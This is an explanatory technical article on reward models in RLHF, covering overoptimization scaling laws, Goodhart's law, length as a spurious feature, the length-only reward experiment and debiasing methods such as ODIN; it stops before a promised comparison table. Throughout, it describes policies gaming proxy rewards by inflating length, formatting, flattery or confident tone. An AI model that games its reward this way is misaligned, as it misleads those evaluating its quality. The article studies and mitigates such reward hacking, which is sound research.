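# Removing length and other spurious features from reward models

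## Reward models, overoptimization and spurious features

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much a person would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns from their choices, and it then scores the far larger number of responses that the language model writes during training. Researchers call the language model in training the *policy* and the reward model's score the *proxy reward*, because the score stands in for a quality that nobody measures directly.

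Length, bullet points, flattery and a confident tone all correlate with human approval. A reward model therefore tends to score them highly, and a policy trained against it produces more of them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ranks amplifying such surface traits as the most common way policies exploit a reward. Many methods now try to remove the influence of these traits on the reward. Judging these methods requires knowing how the reward is made, what goes wrong when a policy optimizes it too hard, and what makes a trait spurious.

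### How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that yields one number. Each training example holds a prompt x, a response y₁ that the rater preferred and a response y₂ that the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability:

Pr(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

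Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point about 73 per cent, a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and the label records which response won but not why, so a response that won because it was correct and one that won because it was long affect training in the same way. If the longer response wins 60 per cent of the pairs and the network has found no better predictor, giving longer responses higher scores lowers the loss. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, so that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one, and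 that a larger sample does not solve this problem.

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is *best-of-N*, which means sampling N responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged but shifts the distribution of responses. The usual measure of this shift is the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of a response. For best-of-N, researchers compute it as log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 6 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats this expression as an upper bound. The same paper shows how to avoid fresh sampling for each N by drawing 256 responses once, sorting them by proxy reward, and weighting the response of rank i by the chance that it would score highest in a random subset of size n.

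Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model π₀, so that the policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where τ sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form: it multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r/τ), then rescales. Small errors in the reward can therefore have large effects. Suppose a bulleted list adds half a point to an otherwise equal response and τ is 0.1. The optimum then favours the bulleted version by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over what the starting model would have done.

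### Overoptimization

*Overoptimization* is the stage at which proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring it with human judges is expensive because it requires new labels at many points during optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the *gold reward*. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized GPT-3-type policies against the proxies and tracked both scores.

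Gold reward rose at first and later declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast gold reward rises at the start, and β describes how strongly it later declines. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably fails there.

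Larger proxy models had smaller β, and more preference data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the curve of gold reward against KL but did not increase the gold reward at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so d is unsuitable for comparing the two methods.

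These curves do not tell what the policy exploited. They relate a distance to a score, and neither contains a term for length, tone or any other property of the text. The sample answers in the paper do not settle it either. To the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The second answer is longer, but it is also more vivid and more like an encyclopedia entry, and it is wrong. Any of the first three properties might have earned the extra points, or something in the wording that no reader would pick out. (At N = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in the average.)

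The pattern Gao and colleagues found also appears in newer models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-N test with N up to 405. The responses chosen by the plain Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the synthetic design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They studied how the peak in gold reward depends on the amount of data. They prove that the gain in gold reward can grow no faster than the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. The peaks they measured fit √(log M) well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest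 proxy, although log M fits that proxy almost as well (0.990). If the peak follows √(log M), more data raises it slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40 per cent.

The theorem treats responses as independent random rewards, with no length, format or tone, and the ceiling still appears. Limited data are therefore enough to cap what optimization can achieve, even when the reward model has no identifiable bias.

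### Spurious features, and why length is a hard case

A *spurious feature* is a property of a response that predicts preference labels but does not itself make the response better. A spurious feature that someone has identified and can measure is a *named shortcut*. Lamparth and colleagues give a formal test for whether a feature makes a response better. Given a list of measurable features, one holds the prompt and all but one feature fixed, and checks whether the expected true reward still varies with the remaining feature. If it does not, that feature is spurious. The result depends on the other features on the list and on the responses examined, so a feature can be spurious in one set of responses but not in another.

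Length doesn't fit the definition of a spurious feature well. Suppose someone asks whether two common medicines can be taken together, and the short answer is "Yes, at normal doses." A second answer adds twenty words on a liver condition that makes the combination dangerous. A third adds twenty words that restate the question and wish the reader well. The second and third answers are equally long, but only the second is better than the first. A reward model that credits length will overrate the third answer, and a correction that cancels all credit for length will underrate the second. Lamparth and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their own test may classify length as relevant.

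*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of content, measured as conditional entropy, and grows with length. GPT-4 both judged the answers and wrote the baseline ones. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50 per cent. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Asking for detailed answers raised win rates, and asking for concise ones lowered them. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judge mainly through information.

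The copying test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a text repeated three times is annoying as well as long, and the penalty for repetition may hide a small bonus for length. But the decomposition does change how to interpret other evidence, including some from the same paper. Ten widely used reward models all scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest, its ordinary answers next and its concise answers lowest, with averages of 4.09, 3.23 and 1.16. Hu and colleagues present this as length bias in the reward models, but they also say the detailed answers held more information, so some of the gap may be justified.

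The same ambiguity affects the standard metric for length-corrected systems, the *length-controlled win rate*, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They fit a logistic regression that predicts a judge model's choice between two answers from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero then gives the win rate predicted for answers of equal length.

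Length control makes the win rate much harder to game. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose moved its plain win rate between 22.9 and 64.3 per cent, but its controlled win rate only between 41.9 and 51.6. The controlled rate can still be gamed somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised a model's controlled win rate from 23 to 29 per cent by changing only the requested length. Evidence on whether length control brings the win rate closer to human judgement is mixed. Dubois and colleagues found that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Hu and colleagues asked people to judge GPT-4's deliberately concise answers and found that these won 10.8 per cent of comparisons, while the plain win rate was 16.0 and the controlled one 35.2. The correction seems to have given the short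 answers credit for information they lacked, but the human judgements can't prove this because people may also favour length for its own sake.

### Kinds of Goodhart failure

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the *regressional* kind, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the *extremal* kind, optimization reaches cases unlike those in which the measure tracked the goal. The *causal* kind arises when someone acts on something that correlates with the goal without causing it, and the *adversarial* kind when another agent with different aims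 manipulates the measure. A spurious feature such as length is an example of the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. The problem also becomes extremal once the policy writes answers longer than any the raters saw, and Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate both kinds.

Each kind of failure should affect the curves differently. With well-behaved noise, regressional failure only slows progress. If the noise varies as much as the true quality, half of each gain in proxy reward is real, and gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore link this kind to α, expect causal failure to look much the same, and attribute β and the decline mainly to extremal failure. They did not test this interpretation. If it is right, removing a shortcut such as length could make more of the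 early gains real without changing the later decline.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward. The curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit the results for these methods. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

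Overoptimization that persists after developers remove length from the reward is called *residual overoptimization*. It could have several causes, and the falling curve alone doesn't show which one produced it. The correction may have missed part of the length effect. The policy may have started exploiting another feature that correlates with length, a shift Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. Or the reward model may have many small, unnamed errors, as any model fitted to limited data would be expected to have.

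## How much of the reward gain was length: the length-only experiment

We need to know how much a shortcut contributed to overoptimization before we can say how much remains without it. Researchers had noticed for years that outputs grow longer during RLHF, but most dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to measure how much of the rise in reward came with the extra length.

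Singhal and colleagues used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness. WebGPT contains 19,600 examples in which people compared long answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, and the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and needed no human labels, because a language model wrote the two replies under different instructions, such as a request to be unhelpful for the rejected one. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy, both built on Llama-7B. The policies started from public versions already trained to imitate example answers. They were then trained for 150 to 200 steps with a KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time.

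### Splitting the rise in reward

Longer outputs had higher rewards on all three datasets. A policy could therefore raise its average reward by writing better-scoring answers of the same length, or simply by writing longer ones. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs of the starting policy and the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one). Within each bucket b they subtracted the starting policy's average reward from the trained policy's, then averaged the differences:

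gain at equal length = Σ w_b · (average reward after − average reward before, in bucket b),

where w_b is the share of all outputs, from both policies together, that fall in the bucket. Dividing this gain by the total rise in reward gives the share that did not come from a shift towards longer outputs.

In an invented example with two length buckets, a starting policy writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1, so its overall average is 0.2. After training, it writes 20 short answers averaging 0 and 80 long ones averaging 1.2, which raises the overall average by 0.76 to 0.96. Short answers gained nothing and long answers gained 0.2. Each bucket holds 100 of the 200 outputs from before and after training, so the two gains get equal weight and the gain at equal length is 0.1, or 13 per cent of the rise. The other 0.66 comes from moving 60 of every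 100 answers from the short bucket to the long one.

The choice of weights matters here. Weighting by the starting policy's mix of lengths would put the share at 5 per cent, and weighting by the trained policy's mix would put it at 21. Singhal and colleagues found that gains did differ between buckets, so other weights would have given somewhat different shares from theirs:

| Dataset | Mean tokens, before and after PPO | Total rise in reward | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
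|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole rise in reward came with longer outputs, and only 2 per cent of it remained at equal length. That figure is uncertain because the comparison uses only length buckets that contain outputs from both policies, and on WebGPT and Stack the two policies hardly overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained policies with three times the KL penalty, which held WebGPT outputs to 120 tokens on average. The gain at equal length was then 0.03 out of a total of 0.20. Ordinary training produced about the same absolute gain at equal length, so the share is larger mainly because the total is smaller.

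Length can also increase within a 20-token bucket. The WebGPT policy gained 0.82 in reward while adding 130 tokens, or about 0.006 per token, so an increase of three or four tokens within each bucket would be enough to produce the entire 0.02.

Stack has a much higher share, partly because the starting policy's answers already averaged 203 tokens and generation stopped at around 256, which left little room to gain by writing more. Singhal and colleagues add that features other than length may matter more for technical questions.

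These shares don't separate deserved reward from undeserved reward. One WebGPT question is which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The starting policy answered paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy answered iron nails and aluminium nails, which is correct, and added a paragraph of explanation. Another question is why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting policy gave one sentence about muscle memory, and after PPO the policy gave a long paragraph concluding that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Both answers moved from a short length bucket to a long one, so the split attributes the gain from both moves to length. The gain at equal length is just as mixed, since a more confident tone or an added list could raise the reward without making the answer longer.

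### A reward for length alone

If reward rises mainly because outputs get longer, then a reward for length alone might train a policy about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

where len(y) is the number of tokens in the response and L is a target length, set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A response of exactly L tokens earns 1, and a response of half that length earns 0.5, whatever either one contains. The rest of the PPO procedure stayed the same, including the KL penalty. They also trained a version without the KL penalty. As a further comparison they drew eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest, which involves no training at all.

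Singhal and colleagues evaluated the policies with the simulated annotators of *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that prompts commercial language models to choose between two answers in place of human raters. Twelve such annotators, running on three OpenAI models including GPT-4, compared each policy with the starting policy on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The table gives each policy's win rate and, in brackets, its mean output length in tokens.

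| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the sampling error of a win rate is about two percentage points, so the first two rows are effectively tied on every dataset. Singhal and colleagues conclude that RLHF's improvements in these settings are largely based on length, and that the reward models do not convincingly outperform a simple rule.

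### Whether the judge explains the result

One objection is that the judges favour length too. In *AlpacaFarm*, people chose the longer of two outputs 62 per cent of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64 per cent of the time. If annotators favour length, a policy trained to write longer answers will look good to them whether or not the answers have improved. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the win rate as additional context. Using ordinary human judges would not have removed the problem. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that crowd workers, experts and language models all favoured longer texts, GPT-4 most strongly and the experts least.

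The two lower rows of the table count against this objection on WebGPT and RLCD. The longest-of-eight answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy, yet won about half of their comparisons or fewer. The policy trained without a KL penalty wrote even longer answers and did little better. A judge that mostly counted tokens would have preferred these longer answers, so training on the length reward must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible, because repetitive padding is improbable under the starting policy and so incurs a large penalty, while more descriptive writing can reach the target length with a smaller one. This seems plausible to the extent that removing the penalty removed most of the benefit, but they did not examine the texts to check.

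The objection holds on Stack, where all four methods land between 57 and 59 per cent, including the one that only picks the longest answer. A judge's preference for longer answers would be enough to explain all four results. Stack is also the dataset where more than half of the reward gain occurred at equal length, yet whatever produced that gain did not help ordinary PPO beat a reward based only on token count. The judges may have missed a real improvement, or the policy may have been exploiting features other than length. The experiment can't distinguish these, and the second possibility is a reason not to treat the gain at equal length as a measure of quality.

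Reproducing ordinary PPO's gain by training only on length also doesn't prove that the original gain came from length. The win rates compare each policy with the starting policy, not with each other, so the two could have won on different prompts for different reasons. The WebGPT lengths suggest that something like this happened, since ordinary PPO added 130 tokens and the length-trained policy added 18, for nearly the same win rate. Either the judges' preference for length levels off after a small increase, or the remaining hundred-odd tokens did as much harm as good.

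The length-only experiment supports the claim that the learned reward models added little that these judges could detect beyond what a length target and a KL penalty already supplied. This is weaker than the conclusion the paper draws from it. The evidence that length drove the rise in *reward* comes from the bucket comparison, and it is fairly strong for WebGPT and RLCD.

### Attempts to remove the length effect

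Singhal and colleagues then intervened at each stage of training to see where the length effect arose. Three of the changes affected the reward model's data:

- Balancing discarded pairs until preferred answers were longer and shorter than rejected ones equally often, by the same amounts.
- Augmentation added 25 per cent more pairs, in which a rejected answer to the right question counts as better than a preferred answer to some other question.
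- Truncation kept roughly the half of the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been least confident.

The *within-prompt correlation* is the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For the unmodified reward models, it was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Balancing brought it to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack, but the WebGPT model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though the balanced data no longer favoured longer answers. Augmentation was the only change that reduced the correlation (to between 0.35 and 0.43) without lowering accuracy.

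Four other changes affected PPO. The first tripled the KL penalty, the second rescaled rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, the third subtracted a length penalty from the reward, and the fourth replaced outputs above a length threshold with others from the same batch. The table below gives win rates against ordinary PPO, so 50 per cent means no loss, again with mean length in brackets. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

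| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no PPO | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Balanced data | no result | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Augmented data | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| Truncated data | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |
| Tripled KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaled reward | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72) |
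| Long outputs replaced | 48% (127) | failed | failed |

No change worked on all three datasets. The changes to PPO usually shortened outputs relative to ordinary PPO, but never back to the starting length, and the final reward was always lower. The two most direct changes, penalizing length and replacing long outputs, each failed on two of the three datasets. When the policy could not gain reward by lengthening its outputs, it often gained no reward at all.

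The main exception is balanced data on Stack. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the one it started from (148 tokens against 203), yet judges who tend to favour longer text preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 57 per cent of the time. A reward model can therefore learn something useful from such data once the length cue is gone. From this result and the PPO runs, Singhal and colleagues concluded that the problem comes mainly from the reward model and its data.

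They explain why balancing so often fell short by looking at which pairs the reward model learns from. They tracked the score difference between the two answers of each training pair over five passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed close to zero, so the reward model had learned almost nothing from them. Where the model confidently agreed with the label, the preferred answer was usually the longer one, and where it confidently disagreed, the preferred answer was usually the shorter one. The longer answer is preferred in only 56 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 60 per cent of Stack pairs and 63 per cent of RLCD pairs. The model came to depend strongly on length despite this mild imbalance, apparently because length was among the few patterns easy enough to learn.

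A side experiment suggests that whether PPO lengthens outputs depends on what the raters were asked to judge. When a reward model was trained on preferences about harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3 within a prompt, presumably because refusals are both short and harmless, and PPO against it did not lengthen outputs. The outputs still eventually "started to look strange", which Singhal and colleagues take as a sign that harmlessness has its own shallow features. They did not identify these features.

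### What has changed since 2023

Reward models have since become much less dependent on length, and several now penalise verbosity. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between length and reward within each prompt, using 64 responses per prompt. For four recent reward models, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 on general instructions and from −0.02 to 0.03 on school mathematics, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The comparison is rough because the prompts and policies differ, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, also found a weak dependence on length, using 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model scored the longest candidate highest for 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

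Even when a reward model's scores correlate only weakly with length among a starting policy's responses, training against it can still make the responses much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used one of the four models that Fein and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose within-prompt correlation on general instructions was 0.13. They trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter policy's responses grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one benchmark. With the same reward model, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, saw growth of only about 10 per cent, although their count includes the policy's hidden reasoning, which may mask growth in the answers. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*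 (2026), an account of building a company's in-house model, reports an increase from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens and attributes it to a reward model that favoured verbose outputs.

The shares of 2, 53 and 27 per cent therefore describe small models and datasets from 2023 and can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The method still applies, because knowing that length doubled isn't enough to work out how much of the reward gain came from length. The same comparison is needed when a checker scores the answers instead of a learned reward model, as in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Its improvements over GRPO tended to be larger in runs where answers had grown more, and the paper concedes that only a length-matched or longer-trained baseline could separate the method's effect from that of longer answers.

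The same split works for any measurable feature, such as the number of bullet points or hedging phrases. Splitting on several features at once is harder. Five features with four bins each make 1,024 combinations, about twice the number of outputs that Singhal and colleagues sampled from each policy, so most combinations would have too few outputs to compare.

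## Separate heads for length and quality: ODIN and its successors

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length effect by changing the preference data and the training algorithm. Another approach changes the reward model instead. Developers give it two outputs, one meant to account for length and one for everything else, and train them together to predict the raters' choices. They discard the length output before training the policy. The reasoning is that if raters chose some answers partly for their length, the reward model has to represent length to predict those choices. When one output already does this, representing length in the other improves the predictions less.

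### The predecessor: a product of experts

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used two networks. The *main expert* was an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the *bias-only expert* had 560 million. The joint reward was the product of their outputs, and both networks learned from the usual Bradley–Terry loss on it. Shen and colleagues relied on the tendency of small networks with high learning rates to pick up simple patterns, rather than adding a term for length to the loss. They also added random noise to the bias-only expert's input, which blurs the meaning of the words but doesn't change how many there are.

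This reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for one built on LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for one built on Alpaca. After PPO, the Alpaca policy's answers averaged 586 tokens, compared with 689 under an ordinary reward model and 513 before training. Human annotators gave this policy a win rate of 57 per cent against ordinary PPO, with ties counted as half a win. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not fully eliminate length bias.

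It is also unclear what the bias-only expert learned. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the main expert's at each of four model sizes (66.7 against 67.5 per cent at the largest). Either the bias-only expert learned a good deal about content, which was lost when it was discarded, or the main expert learned little beyond shallow patterns. One result points to the second explanation. A policy trained against the bias-only expert alone wrote answers of 684 tokens, which a separate reward model built on GPT-J scored at 0.148, below the starting policy's 0.191. The debiased policy scored 0.221 on the same measure and ordinary PPO scored 0.241, although the GPT-J model may itself be biased towards length.

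### How ODIN splits the reward

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept a single network and gave it a second *head*, meaning a final layer that turns the network's internal features into a number. If h is the feature vector for a prompt and response, the two rewards are

quality reward r_Q = W_Q · h, and length reward r_L = W_L · h,

where W_Q and W_L are vectors of learned weights. Three losses and one technical device shape the heads.

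The ranking loss applies to the sum of the rewards. With y₁ as the preferred response,

ranking loss = −log σ(r_Q(x, y₁) + r_L(x, y₁) − r_Q(x, y₂) − r_L(x, y₂)).

If the quality head had to predict the labels alone, it would gain from using length whenever raters favoured long answers. Using the sum lets the length head do that work. But the ranking loss doesn't determine how the heads divide the reward, because moving any part of it from one head to the other leaves the sum unchanged. The division comes from a second loss:

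length loss = |ρ(r_Q, len)| − ρ(r_L, len),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across the responses in a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality reward is uncorrelated with length and the length reward is perfectly correlated with it. Without the absolute value, training would push the quality head towards a correlation of −1, and it would reward brevity. Without the second term, nothing would make the length head represent length in particular.

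A correlation of zero within training batches may not carry over to the unusual responses that a policy writes during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues therefore added a third loss, which encourages the heads to use different directions in the feature space:

orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|.

The orthogonality loss is zero when the two heads' weight vectors are perpendicular. Leaving it out made little difference to the reward model. The correlation with length went from −0.03 to −0.05, and accuracy rose from 69.2 to 70.1 per cent. But policies were better when their reward model had been trained with the loss.

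Both added losses have a trivial solution. If every weight in W_Q is zero, the quality head gives all responses the same score, which correlates with nothing, and the product of the weight vectors is zero too. To prevent this collapse, ODIN uses *weight normalisation*, which treats the direction of a weight vector separately from its size. The full objective is

ranking loss + λ_L · (length loss on preferred responses + length loss on rejected responses) + λ_O · orthogonality loss,

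with both λ_L and λ_O set to 1. Reinforcement learning then uses r_Q alone, since keeping the sum would restore the reward for length. (The method takes its name from the Norse god who gave up an eye for wisdom.)

### The test of ODIN

Chen and colleagues built the reward model and the policy on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The preference data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The preprint of *ODIN* (2024) reports 22,065 comparisons for the reward model and 7,494 prompts for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each sampled response with the one the policy produces when it always picks the most probable next token.

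GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The result was a *win score*:

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts.

A score of 50 means as many wins as losses, and 80 means that wins exceeded losses by 30 per cent of the prompts. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, Chen and colleagues plotted the win score against average length and compared the best score each method reached at each length. They searched more training settings for the ordinary reward model than for ODIN, including reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards, and a length penalty. ODIN still reached higher win scores with both algorithms wherever answers averaged at least 210 tokens. The starting policy's answers averaged 220 tokens.

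Eight college students then compared policies whose responses had similar average lengths, using 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred the ODIN policy to the one trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty in all five comparisons, by the widest margin when both policies' responses averaged about 260 tokens. Their instructions listed brevity among the criteria, but matching the lengths should have limited its influence. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, scores stayed within one point of the starting policy's, except for an improvement of about two points on TruthfulQA.

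In one example, *ODIN* compares how two policies respond when asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy replied in 18 tokens that this was incorrect and that the sum is 8. The policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty used 69 tokens, mostly to repeat the correction and offer more help.

These results show a better trade-off between win score and length, but they don't measure how much reward hacking remained. Chen and colleagues wanted a test that worked with real human preferences, so they had no gold reward and used length as the indicator of reward hacking. Length would not have revealed a policy that had started to exploit confident tone or formatting without writing more, and GPT-4 might have counted the change as an improvement.

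### Near-zero correlation and a large remaining gap

On held-out responses, the ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.451 with length, compared with −0.03 for ODIN's quality head. Two rank correlations, which also detect relationships that rise steadily without following a straight line, fell below 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent, although the longer response was preferred in 66 per cent of the test pairs. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the quality head makes better use of content.

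They also report accuracy separately by which response raters preferred. When raters preferred the longer response, the quality head was 82.4 per cent accurate, down from 86.8 for the ordinary reward model. When raters preferred the shorter one, it was 45.4 per cent accurate, up from 39.3 but still worse than chance. The gap between these accuracies therefore shrank only from 47.5 to 37.0 points. Since raters preferred the longer response in 66 per cent of pairs, these figures imply that the quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73 per cent of all pairs, compared with about 78 per cent for the ordinary reward model.

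Both findings can hold because the correlation pools responses to different prompts, while accuracy compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 1 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that score 0.5 and 1.5. The longer answer scores higher both times, yet the correlation across the four answers is zero. ODIN's losses allow this because the ranking loss depends only on score differences within a pair, so the network can lower every score for prompts that tend to get long answers. This reduces the correlation in the batch without changing which response in each pair scores higher. Chen and colleagues do not report a within-prompt correlation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement arose this way.

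Some of the remaining gap may also be legitimate. Hu and colleagues argued that longer answers often contain more information, so even a perfect judge of quality might favour them in most pairs. Raters' mistakes would then be enough to create a gap. For example, if the better answer is longer in 70 per cent of pairs and raters choose wrongly 10 per cent of the time regardless of length, the longer answer wins 66 per cent of pairs, as it did in the test data. A perfect judge would agree with the raters in 95 per cent of the pairs that the longer answer won but only 79 per cent of those that the shorter one won, because mistakes make up a larger share of the shorter answer's wins. If raters erred 20 per cent of the time and the better answer were longer in 77 per cent of pairs, agreement would be 93 and 55 per cent, a gap as wide as ODIN's.

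These error rates are invented, and ODIN was less accurate than the perfect judge on both kinds of pair. But the calculation shows that unequal accuracies, like a correlation of zero, aren't enough to tell whether a model is biased.

### Whether length should always be removed

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object to suppressing length equally for every prompt. Some questions call for a detailed explanation and others for a direct answer, so they expect uniform suppression to do the most harm where readers want length. When they tested ODIN on the WebGPT data, again with Vicuna-7B, accuracy fell from 62.2 to 57.9 per cent, not far above the 56 per cent that always choosing the longer answer would achieve. Balancing the data, the remedy from Singhal and colleagues, gave 59.1 per cent.

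Bu and colleagues report separate failure rates for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won. The table converts these rates to accuracies and lists them beside the figures from Chen and colleagues. It also includes ALBM, the method Bu and colleagues propose. The correlations are Pearson for OpenAssistant and Spearman, a rank correlation, for WebGPT.

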